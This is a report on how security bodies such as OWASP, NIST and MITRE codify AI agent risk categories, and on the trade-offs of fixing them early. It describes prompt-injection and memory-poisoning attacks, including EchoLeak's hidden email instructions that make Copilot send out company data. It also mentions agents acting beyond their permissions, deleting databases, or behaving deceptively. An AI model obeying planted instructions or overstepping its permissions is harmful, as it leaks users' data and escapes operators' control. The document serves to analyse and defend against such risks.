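# The costs of codifying AI agent risk categories while the technology is still changing

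## The agent risk lists of 2025 and 2026 and what they contain

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement at each step. Agents write and run code, manage mail and calendars, and buy goods. From February 2025 onward, security projects, companies and standards bodies published lists of the ways agents fail or attackers abuse them. Each list sorts these failures and attacks into named risk categories. Codifying the categories means publishing them with fixed names and identifiers, so that others can refer to them, test against them or require their use. Agents changed quickly during the same period, and it is unclear whether fixing the categories so early does more good than harm.

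Computer security has a long record of such lists. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, has published the Web Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications, since 2003 and revises it every few years. Its LLM Top 10 covers applications built on large language models, and a third version appeared in August 2026. The previous version had a single entry on agents, "Excessive Agency". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project wanted to cover agents in more depth. OWASP published the Agentic Top 10, the best known of the agent lists, in December 2025.

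### The parts of an agent and their risks

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent can act on its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asks only about systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It defines an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) names planning, memory and tool use as the core capabilities. Agents differ in how much the model decides, from hard-coded workflows to systems in which the model's reasoning alone determines the next step.

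The best-known weakness comes from the model, which reads instructions and data as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by using input text to make the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The usual result in a chatbot is a bad answer, but in an agent the attacker can change the plan. OWASP describes a slow variant in which an attacker plants small sub-goals that pull the agent away from its task while its reasoning still looks sound. Even with no attacker present, models can pursue a goal by means the operator would have forbidden.

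Agents act through tools, which many reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data. An attacker who cannot open a database may trick an agent that can, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Limits on each tool are not enough, because an agent may fetch confidential records with one permitted tool and then include them in a reply that the wrong person sees. If the agent also writes and runs code, anyone who controls that code can run commands on the machine that hosts it.

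An attack stored in an agent's memory can affect its later actions. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent until its memory records chartered flights as free, so later bookings bypass the payment check. When several agents work together, an error can spread between them. For example, one agent may mistake a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, and the agents after it then rely on that judgement. The human approval meant to catch such cases can fail because attackers can flood reviewers with requests and people tend to accept confident explanations.

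### Taxonomies, top tens, catalogues and standards

Most of the published documents are lists of named items with descriptions. They look alike, but they differ in purpose and in how binding they are.

A taxonomy is a set of categories meant to sort a whole field of cases by stated principles. Microsoft published one for agents in April 2025 that classifies each failure in two ways. A failure concerns either security (the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system) or safety (harm to users or society at large), and it is either novel, meaning unique to agents, or already known from other AI systems. Faulty communication between agents is novel, while bias and hallucination are existing failures that matter more once a system can act. Engineers use a taxonomy to check whether they have overlooked a kind of case, but nobody is required to follow it. Microsoft called this one a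 first iteration and has since issued a second version.

A top-ten list ranks categories chosen for their importance and is not presented as complete. A team with little time can use it to decide where to look first. Following it is voluntary, although a customer or an auditor can make it a condition of doing business.

Catalogues of attack techniques are more detailed. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which breaks attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it). ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020. MITRE added techniques aimed at agents in autumn 2025, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version. Analysts use ATLAS to describe attacks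 step by step, and testers use it to plan red teaming, in which they attack a system as an adversary would.

A control catalogue lists defences. The standard example is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies must choose controls from it for their own systems, and private firms can use it voluntarily. NIST can adapt the catalogue to a new technology with an overlay, a selection of controls tailored to one type of system. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list a session on overlays for AI in the agenda.

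Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Europe's ETSI adopt formal standards through a fixed procedure of drafting, comment and approval. These standards contain requirements that an assessor can check a product or organisation against, but they bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. Sotiropoulos (2026) reports in *Agentic Security* that a guide he wrote for the British government's AI cybersecurity code of practice is now part of an ETSI standard on baseline security for AI. That standard covers AI in general. The agent lists from OWASP, Microsoft and MITRE are not formal standards.

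### The threat list of February 2025

OWASP (2024) announced its agent initiative in December 2024 and promised the first documents for February. It released *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which lists fifteen threats numbered T1 to T15, on 17 February 2025. This taxonomy later became part of a suite of five documents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the suite as moving from the taxonomy to threat modelling, security controls, the ranked top ten and a governance guide.

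Three of the fifteen threats concern the agent's reasoning. In intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6), an attacker redirects the agent's plans. Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) can arise without an attacker. Repudiation and untraceability (T8) means that poor logging leaves nobody able to reconstruct what the agent did. The threats to memory are memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination attacks (T5), in which an agent stores a false statement and builds on it. The threats to tools and execution are tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4) and unexpected remote code execution (T11). Identity spoofing and impersonation (T9) involves false identities for users or agents. Attackers can also target people, by overwhelming the human in the loop (T10) or by using the agent to manipulate its user (T15). Groups of agents also face communication poisoning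 (T12), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), which exploit the trust agents place in one another when they delegate work.

OWASP limited the list to threats that agents create or alter and sent readers to its older lists for everything else. It had trouble keeping to that limit. Version 1.1, of December 2025, adds T16 for flaws in protocols such as MCP and T17 for compromise of the supply chain (the models, libraries and tools that go into an agent). Yet in the same version, OWASP still explains that it has added no separate supply-chain threat because the LLM Top 10 already covers the subject.

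### The ten entries of the Agentic Top 10

OWASP (2025) released the Agentic Top 10 on 10 December 2025, after what it said was more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The table describes each entry in one line and includes the incident that Sotiropoulos and colleagues linked to it at the launch.

| Identifier | Entry | Meaning | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal with an attacker's | EchoLeak |
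| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool it has permission to use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts on credentials or authority it should never have inherited | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, model or outside agent loaded at run time carries hostile behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
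| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault or false signal spreads through linked agents | None |
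| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's account convinces them | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit "meltdown" |

EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, illustrates how the first entry works. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. An employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot reads the hidden text as part of its task, gathers the earlier messages and attachments, and sends them out of the company. The employee does not have to click anything, and Copilot uses only permissions the employee already holds, so ordinary access controls do not flag the attack.

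For the four entries with no named incident, Sotiropoulos gives illustrative scenarios, such as a defence agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sets off a chain of shutdowns. These scenarios show that such failures are conceivable, but the launch post's assurance that the risks "are not theoretical" would lead a reader to expect stronger evidence.

The names had not fully settled either. OWASP's press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" for ASI01, and Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides use both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" for ASI06. The identifiers are the same throughout, so they are safer to cite than the names.

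### NIST's programme on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on 8 January 2026 that set out three classes of new risk: adversarial attacks on models during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has compromised. CAISI also asked how threats to agents had changed over time and how they were likely to evolve, information that would help anyone revising risk categories.

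On 17 February, before the deadline for comments, NIST launched a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out the programme's three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The guidelines NIST plans to produce under the first pillar are voluntary, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

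NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), was published in May and summarizes the responses to the January request. It found wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adaptation. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help with information sharing, and promote standards. Both sides of the dispute over early codification can cite these findings, which show demand for common guidance but also show that the field had not yet worked out how to apply its older methods to agents.

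More specific work followed. Fisher (2026) opened a NIST series on agent identity in August with *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants and lists updating NIST's incident response guidelines as future work. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an order of 29 September 2026 made the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

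In October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for developers who train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The term would therefore exclude EchoLeak, OWASP's example for ASI01, but could cover an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative.

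On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official list of attacks on agents. It concentrates on agents and has a separate index of agent attacks, which NIST intends for "fine-grain referencing". It arranges attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the January 2024 and 2025 editions as AI 100-2 but numbered this one SP 2400-102, so anyone who cited the earlier editions by number now has two numbers to track. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

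### The lists beside the technology

The next table lists these publications alongside some developments in the technology. Computer-use agents operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps.

| Date | Lists and standards work | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases computer use for its Claude models |
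| November 2024 | | Anthropic publishes MCP |
| December 2024 | OWASP announces its agent initiative | |
| January 2025 | | OpenAI releases Operator, a computer-use agent for the web |
| February 2025 | OWASP's *Threats and Mitigations*, 15 threats | |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes | Google announces Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents |
| Autumn 2025 | Agent techniques in MITRE ATLAS | First release of OpenClaw, under another name |
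| December 2025 | Agentic Top 10; *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1, 17 threats | |
| January 2026 | NIST's request for information | OpenClaw takes its present name and spreads widely |
| February 2026 | NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | |
| May 2026 | NIST AI 800-5, summary of responses | |
| August 2026 | Third version of the LLM Top 10 | |
| October 2026 | Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | |
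| November 2026 | NIST's draft taxonomy with an index of agent attacks | |

MCP was three months old when the first threat list appeared, but OWASP did not list flaws in such protocols as a separate threat until the end of 2025. OpenClaw became popular in the weeks after the Agentic Top 10 came out. By April 2026 OWASP was preparing another list, the Agentic Skills Top 10, for the risks of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The new list suggests how soon people felt they needed finer categories, though it does not prove the old one wrong, since a malicious skill fits ASI04 reasonably well.

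### Claimed benefits and possible costs

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that the Agentic Top 10 creates a shared language for the major risks, and Helen Oakley, a security executive, said that it shows teams where to start. Both helped to produce or review the list and made these comments in OWASP's own press release, so their praise is weak evidence. However, NIST also gives the need for a common language as a reason for its own taxonomy.

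A third benefit is being able to compare incidents, and some work on this already exists. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns at least one Agentic Top 10 code to each of 451 records and gives a written rule for every code so that a second reader can check the assignment. The result is a crosswalk, which matches the categories of one scheme to those of another. The registry's counts cover only its own records, so they do not show how common each kind of failure is in the world.

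A risk list can cause problems at each stage, from drafting to revision. Editors who choose categories while incidents are few may choose the wrong ones. They may draw boundaries that split one attack between two entries, or leave a serious failure outside all of them. Customers, insurers or regulators may make the list an obligation before anyone knows whether its categories hold up. Testers may check only for what is on the list, especially once people judge products by coverage, the share of a scheme's categories that a tool, test suite or framework addresses to some degree. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), for instance, reports that its benchmark represents 11 of the 25 categories in the LLM Top 10 and OWASP's first threat list, and a single attack is enough for a category to count. Revision becomes more expensive with every contract, test suite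 and crosswalk that cites the old identifiers. This can lead to lock-in, where replacing a scheme is so expensive that people keep it after a better one is available.

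## How a risk gets onto a list

Editors of a risk list have more candidate risks than they can include. In OWASP's projects, volunteers propose entries, the project leaders gather evidence, reviewers and the public comment on a draft, and for some editions practitioners vote. As TechBeacon explained in 2017, OWASP does not own the projects, so the leaders make the major decisions under a shared handbook and code of conduct.

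Evidence is scarce when a technology is new. Jeff Williams, who started the Web Top 10 with Dave Wichers, recalled in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017) that the 2003 edition was "just anecdotal". Steve Wilson, the founder of the LLM Top 10, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks in its first version had been purely theoretical. Records also lag behind events. In an interview reposted by malware.news, Wilson said his team surveyed practitioners for the second version in 2024 because they might be seeing new risks that the project's data did not yet show.

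An early list consists mostly of expert judgement. Its quality depends on who the experts are and how the project's leaders turn the experts' opinions into a ranking.

### How OWASP chose the Agentic Top 10

John Sotiropoulos chaired the Agentic Top 10 and Keren Katz co-led it. They could draw on the fifteen threats OWASP had published in February 2025. The team published an early draft and, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, received thousands of comments, some from national cybersecurity agencies and regulators. They also report hundreds of contributors, while OWASP's press release for the list gives the number as over 100.

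A review board then examined the work, and the launch post names eleven members. Apostol Vassilev came from NIST, and Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Peter Bryan and Dan Jones lead Microsoft's AI red team. Cisco, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Zenity each had one employee on the board. The other two were the security writer Chris Hughes and Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI. Six of the eleven worked for companies that sell agents, the platforms agents run on, or products to secure them. They probably see failures that never become public, which is a good reason to ask them, but they also have a commercial interest in which failures customers worry about.

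Some of the reviewers also contributed to other lists. Vassilev, for example, is the first author of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures also cites OWASP's threat list. Agreement among the lists is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had been developed independently.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues do not describe a vote or scoring formula, so a reader of the announcement cannot tell why memory poisoning came sixth rather than third, or which candidates narrowly missed the ten. They offer one incident each as evidence for six of the entries. They name none for ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse), ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication), ASI08 (Cascading Failures) or ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation), though they mention leaked credentials for ASI03 without identifying a case.

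A single incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether some failure left off the list is more common. A risk can also be real without a recorded incident. Few organisations were running large groups of linked agents in 2025, so insecure messages and cascading failures had little opportunity to cause harm. Incidents can also go unnoticed. If a person approves a harmful action because an agent explained it persuasively, the log entry looks like any other approval.

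There is a reasonable case for listing such risks anyway, because engineers are designing the protocols between agents now, and authentication is easier to build in at that stage than to add after an attack. But a speculative entry takes the place of another, and ten numbered entries in the same format look equally well supported. OWASP could have reduced this problem by marking each entry with the kind of evidence behind it, as MITRE does for techniques in ATLAS.

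### The 2017 dispute over the Web Top 10

OWASP had already been through a public fight over an entry with little data behind it. In May 2016 Wichers, who led the Web Top 10, asked security firms and anyone else with vulnerability records to submit them for the next edition. He published a release candidate in April 2017, with comments open until 30 June and a final version due in July or August. The candidate added two entries, A7 "Insufficient Attack Protection", which drew most of the anger, and A10 "Underprotected APIs" (APIs are interfaces through which one program calls another).

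A7 required an application to detect, log and block attacks as well as reject malformed input. According to TechBeacon, critics said the submitted data did not support the entry. They also said organisations would struggle to comply without buying a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches the application, or runtime application self-protection (RASP), which watches for attacks from inside the running program. Opponents also accused the project's leaders of ulterior motives. Williams was co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold RASP. A new entry would spread into other companies' products, because makers of vulnerability scanners and bug bounty platforms already sorted their findings by the Web Top 10.

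Williams denied the accusation in Contrast Security's reply. He argued that the company gained far more from older entries such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. More than 20 vendors were building RASP, which he took as a sign that application owners had a real problem. The entry did not require RASP, since developers could detect impossible requests themselves or use free tools such as AppSensor. He added that he had been teaching the idea for at least 15 years.

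Williams also defended listing a risk before the data supported it. The 2007 edition had included cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. He said that data later supported this choice. The 2013 edition had added the use of software libraries with known vulnerabilities, which he said had refocused the industry on a neglected problem. Critics had made similar accusations in 2013 about Aspect Security, another company he had helped to found.

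In a May 2017 post on OWASP's blog, the staff member who oversaw its projects sided with the leaders, with some reservations. He had seen no breach of the rules and considered this release the most open yet, because Wichers had put the collected data on GitHub for anyone to check. He praised Brian Glas, who had used that data to publish two analyses. He wrote that every edition has "perceived winners and losers" among vendors because somebody has to narrow the risks down to ten.

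Williams's motives are impossible to establish from outside, but the argument does not depend on them. A7 differed from the entries around it. SQL injection, for example, is a flaw that a developer can remove by rewriting the program. "Insufficient Attack Protection" is the absence of a defence, so the entry could apply even to a program with no flaws. Williams anticipated this objection and asked whether the lack of a defence is not itself a vulnerability. In some settings it may be, but such an entry amounts to advising every reader to acquire a defence, which benefits companies that sell one in a way that an entry on SQL injection does not. His figure of 20 vendors makes favouritism towards Contrast less likely, but it also means that 20 companies stood to gain.

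OWASP rejected the release candidate. A new team that included Glas took over the project, reopened the call for data and ran a survey of practitioners that more than 500 people answered. The team chose eight entries from the data and two from the survey, and the final list came out in November 2017 without A7 or A10. One of the two survey entries, "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", covers the part of A7 about noticing an attack, but ordinary logs are enough to satisfy it.

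The dispute delayed the list by about three months. It also led OWASP to set in advance how many places judgement could fill, and to have a larger group do the judging. Vendors kept some influence because the data came largely from specialist application security firms, which report what their tools and testers look for. But a single firm could no longer put its own idea on the list without persuading a few hundred other people.

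### Vendors around the current lists

Security companies are at least as involved in the AI lists as they were in the Web Top 10. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security software company. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors of its generative AI project and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. The same release promoted the project's directory of AI security products and carried statements from several vendors, including Palo Alto Networks, which described itself as a contributor to the Top 10. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, sat on the review board of the Agentic Top 10. He said that Excessive Agency's high rank in the new LLM list "tells enterprises where to start".

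None of this shows that a sponsor bought an entry. OWASP announced the four sponsors a month after it had published the LLM list, and Bargury's advice is consistent with the incident data. The entries also look better than A7 did, since all ten in the Agentic Top 10 describe something going wrong and none describes a missing product. For Excessive Agency, OWASP recommends giving the model fewer tools with narrower functions and permissions, which is less convenient but requires no purchase. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says that application security teams have known most of the necessary measures, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials, for twenty years. It also says that companies must first inventory their AI components, a service Mend.io sells.

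The experts are more likely to be influenced by what they see in their daily work. People who defend systems for a living think about attackers, and their employers sell protection against them, which gives them little reason to think about a model that makes mistakes without being attacked. The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 offers some evidence on this, because OWASP compared the experts' vote with a record of incidents.

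### The vote and the incidents in the 2026 LLM Top 10

Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as the leads of the edition, which OWASP (2026) published at the start of August. Hundreds of practitioners voted on the risks, as in earlier years. The team also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for about three quarters of an entry's score and the incidents for the rest.

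The table compares the vote with the incidents for the four entries where Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describe both.

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | First | Outside the ten | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | High | Close to the vote | 2 |
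| Excessive Agency | High | Close to the vote | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

The experts did well on two of the four. On Excessive Agency, the entry that matters most for agents, practitioners expected harm from models with too many tools and permissions, and recorded incidents support this view. They misjudged Misinformation, as might be expected of security people. Mend.io infers that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, but a count of incidents does not measure expense. The count may also reflect which incidents get reported to a database of AI harms. People who relied on a false answer can often report it themselves, whereas a company that has lost data to an attacker may prefer to keep quiet.

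People can agree on how often a failure occurs and still disagree about whether its category is a good one. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make the system less secure. The word "excessive" implies that the problem is too much agency and the remedy is to reduce it, but incident counts cannot show whether that remedy is right.

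### What the weights do

A made-up example shows how much the weights favour the vote. Suppose that each entry has a vote score *V* and an incident score *I*, both between 0 and 1, and that its total is

*S* = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*.

Entry A gets the highest possible vote but has no recorded incidents. Entry B gets a moderate vote of 0.6 and has an incident score of 0.9. OWASP weights votes at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675, and A ranks higher. The next table repeats the calculation with other weights.

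| Entry | Vote | Incidents | 75% vote, 25% incidents | 65% vote, 35% incidents | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.705 | 0.75 |

A stays ahead as long as the vote counts for more than about 69% of the score. With OWASP's weights, an entry beats a rival with more incidents if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. An entry with no votes cannot score above 0.25, however many incidents it has. Misinformation was in roughly this position. An entry with a vote of 0.2 and the maximum incident score would total 0.4, and a rival with no incidents would overtake it with a vote of 0.54.

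According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave two reasons for this choice. They said the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of incident data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry where belief and evidence differ widely, but not to rewrite the list on its own. This is sensible for a first attempt, but noise becomes a weaker argument as more years of data accumulate. If OWASP keeps the same weights in later editions, it will need a different reason for them.

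### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," its project leaders wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti goes further and tells readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

The explanation is plausible, since good defences reduce incidents just as flood barriers reduce floods. But it means no incident count could contradict the experts' vote, because a high count would have confirmed their ranking and a low count is now taken to confirm it too. Spending on defence doesn't settle whether the ranking is right either. Teams spend on what they believe is dangerous, and they may believe prompt injection is dangerous partly because it has topped OWASP's list for three editions.

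There are at least two other explanations. Voters may overrate prompt injection, perhaps because it is the oldest and best-known weakness of language models. Or the records may undercount it, because prompt injection is a method of attack and people usually notice and report the result. In EchoLeak, for example, planted text led to a leak of company data. If each record gets only one label, a classifier could reasonably file such a case under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and it would not be counted as prompt injection.

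Data that OWASP could collect would help to separate the three.

| Data | If defences keep the count low | If voters overrate the risk | If the records hide the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' logs of attempted injections | Many serious attempts, few successes | Few serious attempts | Many attempts, with successes logged under their results |
| Incidents at organisations with weak defences | Many more than at well-defended ones | Few at both | Few at both until someone traces the causes |
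| A second reading of incidents filed under other categories | Injection is rarely the cause | Injection is rarely the cause | Injection is often the cause |

The second reading would be the easiest, because OWASP already has the 6,639 records. Two people could each read the same few hundred and record the entry point separately from the harm. How often they disagreed would also give a rough idea of how far to trust the classifiers. The logs would be harder to get, because the companies that own them have little reason to share them.

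Experts' comments about the defences do not fit the explanation very well. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every known measure makes an attack less likely to succeed but none makes it impossible. Wilson said in the same article that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP's main advice in the new edition is to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit the damage. If models are still easy to fool, it must be mostly the limits around them, such as narrow permissions, that keep the count down. That is possible, but Excessive Agency is third on the list because many systems lack those limits.

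OWASP treated a low count differently in 2017, when its Web Top 10 dropped cross-site request forgery, the entry Williams had held up as a successful prediction. The flaw had turned up in only about 5% of applications, and the editors noted that many development frameworks now included defences against it. Successful defence was a reason to remove that entry, but in 2026 it became a reason to keep prompt injection in first place. The two decisions can be reconciled, because the 5% came from tests that directly measured how many applications had the flaw, and a framework can block request forgery by default. Nobody has an equivalent default for prompt injection. But this argument justifies the ranking by the nature of the flaw, so it would hold whatever the incident count was.

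On present evidence, ranking prompt injection first is a defensible judgement about how much damage the flaw could do, but the incidents neither support nor refute it. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. A single score combines the two and hides the difference. Publishing both ranks beside the final one would let readers with different priorities choose between them.

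Better records may be slow to arrive. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems…* that this duty covers something different from the risk that rose to third place. If an agent deletes files using permissions its owner gave it, there may be no vulnerability that the manufacturer has to report.

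The Agentic Top 10 has not been through such a comparison. Its leaders could start with the 451 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which already carry the list's codes, although a registry that gathers public reports will have the same gaps as OWASP's own collection. Sorting more incidents into existing categories can change the order of the entries, but it will not reveal a missing one unless somebody studies the cases that fit badly. In 2026 OWASP kept all ten subjects in the LLM Top 10, renaming one entry and widening several others to cover new kinds of attack.

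## Where categories draw their lines and what falls between them

Incidents that fit badly into a set of risk categories can reveal faults in the categories. Some incidents belong in several categories. Others clearly belong in one, but that category leaves out what made them dangerous. Computer scientists ran into the first problem decades before AI agents, when they tried to classify security flaws in operating systems.

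### What a good classification needs

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, classified 50 documented flaws. They argued that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe from which those specimens are drawn", because it determines what people record and which cases they treat as alike. They classified every flaw in three ways, by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appears. One computer virus, for example, is classed as malicious code by how it entered, as a flaw introduced during operation by when it entered, and as a flaw in system initialisation by where it appears. These classifications do not conflict, because each divides the flaws by a single stated principle.

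Landwehr and colleagues wanted the classes within each set to be exclusive, so that a flaw could go in only one. They achieved this where they could but admitted that it was often infeasible at the finer levels. A Trojan horse (a program that poses as a useful service) may leak secrets through a channel that the designers never meant for communication. This attack involves two flaws, and probably only the Trojan horse is malicious. Whether something counts as a flaw also depends on context. Letting users install their own programs seems unsafe in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd.

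Two people classifying the same case should also reach the same answer. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) wanted every vulnerability to have one place in a taxonomy, just as an animal has one place in the biological hierarchy from kingdom to species. Analysts could then count the known instances of each class and decide where to direct their efforts. But when they tried to classify two security flaws under three earlier schemes, Bishop and Bailey found more than one way to do it in every scheme.

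The right class for a flaw can depend on who is classifying it. Suppose a program accepts an over-long input, which overwrites part of its memory and then runs as code. A programmer would say the program failed to check its input. An operating system designer might say the system should never have run data as code. Both are right, and a scheme with a class for each gives no reason to choose one over the other.

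Biology may have been a misleading model. Each species has one place in the tree because species descend from common ancestors, but security flaws have no ancestry. Ten years later Bishop helped to write *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006), which dropped the single-class requirement and sorted vulnerabilities by the conditions that must hold for them to exist. Under this scheme, a vulnerability that depends on two conditions can belong to two classes without ambiguity.

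The 1994 taxonomy also shows how the cases at hand shape the categories. Of the 50 flaws, 35 were in operating systems, which had seven classes, and one was in application software, which had a single class. Landwehr and colleagues warned that network and application flaws were becoming more important and that the distribution might shift. Nine years later, OWASP published the first Web Top 10, which is entirely about applications. Sorting those risks by location under the 1994 scheme would have put most of them in the same class.

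### Shared names and leftover cases

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification as one with consistent principles, exclusive categories and complete coverage. They had found no working system that met all three conditions and doubted that any could. Their main example, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), follows at least four principles. Many people therefore regard it as a nomenclature, an agreed set of names that need not follow any principle. In Paris, for example, some streets are named after battles and others after trees.

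The distinction between a nomenclature and a classification helps in judging the benefits that supporters claim for the Agentic Top 10. A nomenclature is enough to give practitioners a shared language, because two engineers can discuss memory poisoning as long as both know roughly what it covers. Comparing how often different failures occur requires a classification, so the names' usefulness to engineers is not evidence that counts made under them are meaningful.

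Bowker and Star also write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider unavoidable but dangerous. Cases without a category end up in a residual class such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". The 1948 edition of the ICD, for example, divided deaths caused by animals according to whether the animal was venomous, and gave only dogs and rats separate categories. A clerk could still record a death caused by a wolf, and the statistics would be complete, but nobody could later tell from them how many people wolves had killed.

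The Agentic Top 10 has no "other" category. Someone classifying an incident that fits none of the ten entries well must stretch one of them or leave the incident out. The editors therefore don't see a growing number of cases marked "other", which would be the clearest sign that the list needs a new entry.

### EchoLeak in the Agentic Top 10

OWASP and the security companies Fidelis Security and NeuralTrust all link EchoLeak to ASI01. The table also checks the other nine entries, using the minimum evidence that *The Agent Incident Registry* requires for each code. It considers the variant in which an email with hidden instructions makes Copilot send out company data.

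| Entry | What the entry is about | Does EchoLeak fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | What happens to the agent's decisions | Yes. Hidden text redirects Copilot |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | What the agent does | Yes. Copilot uses legitimate functions unsafely, within its permissions |
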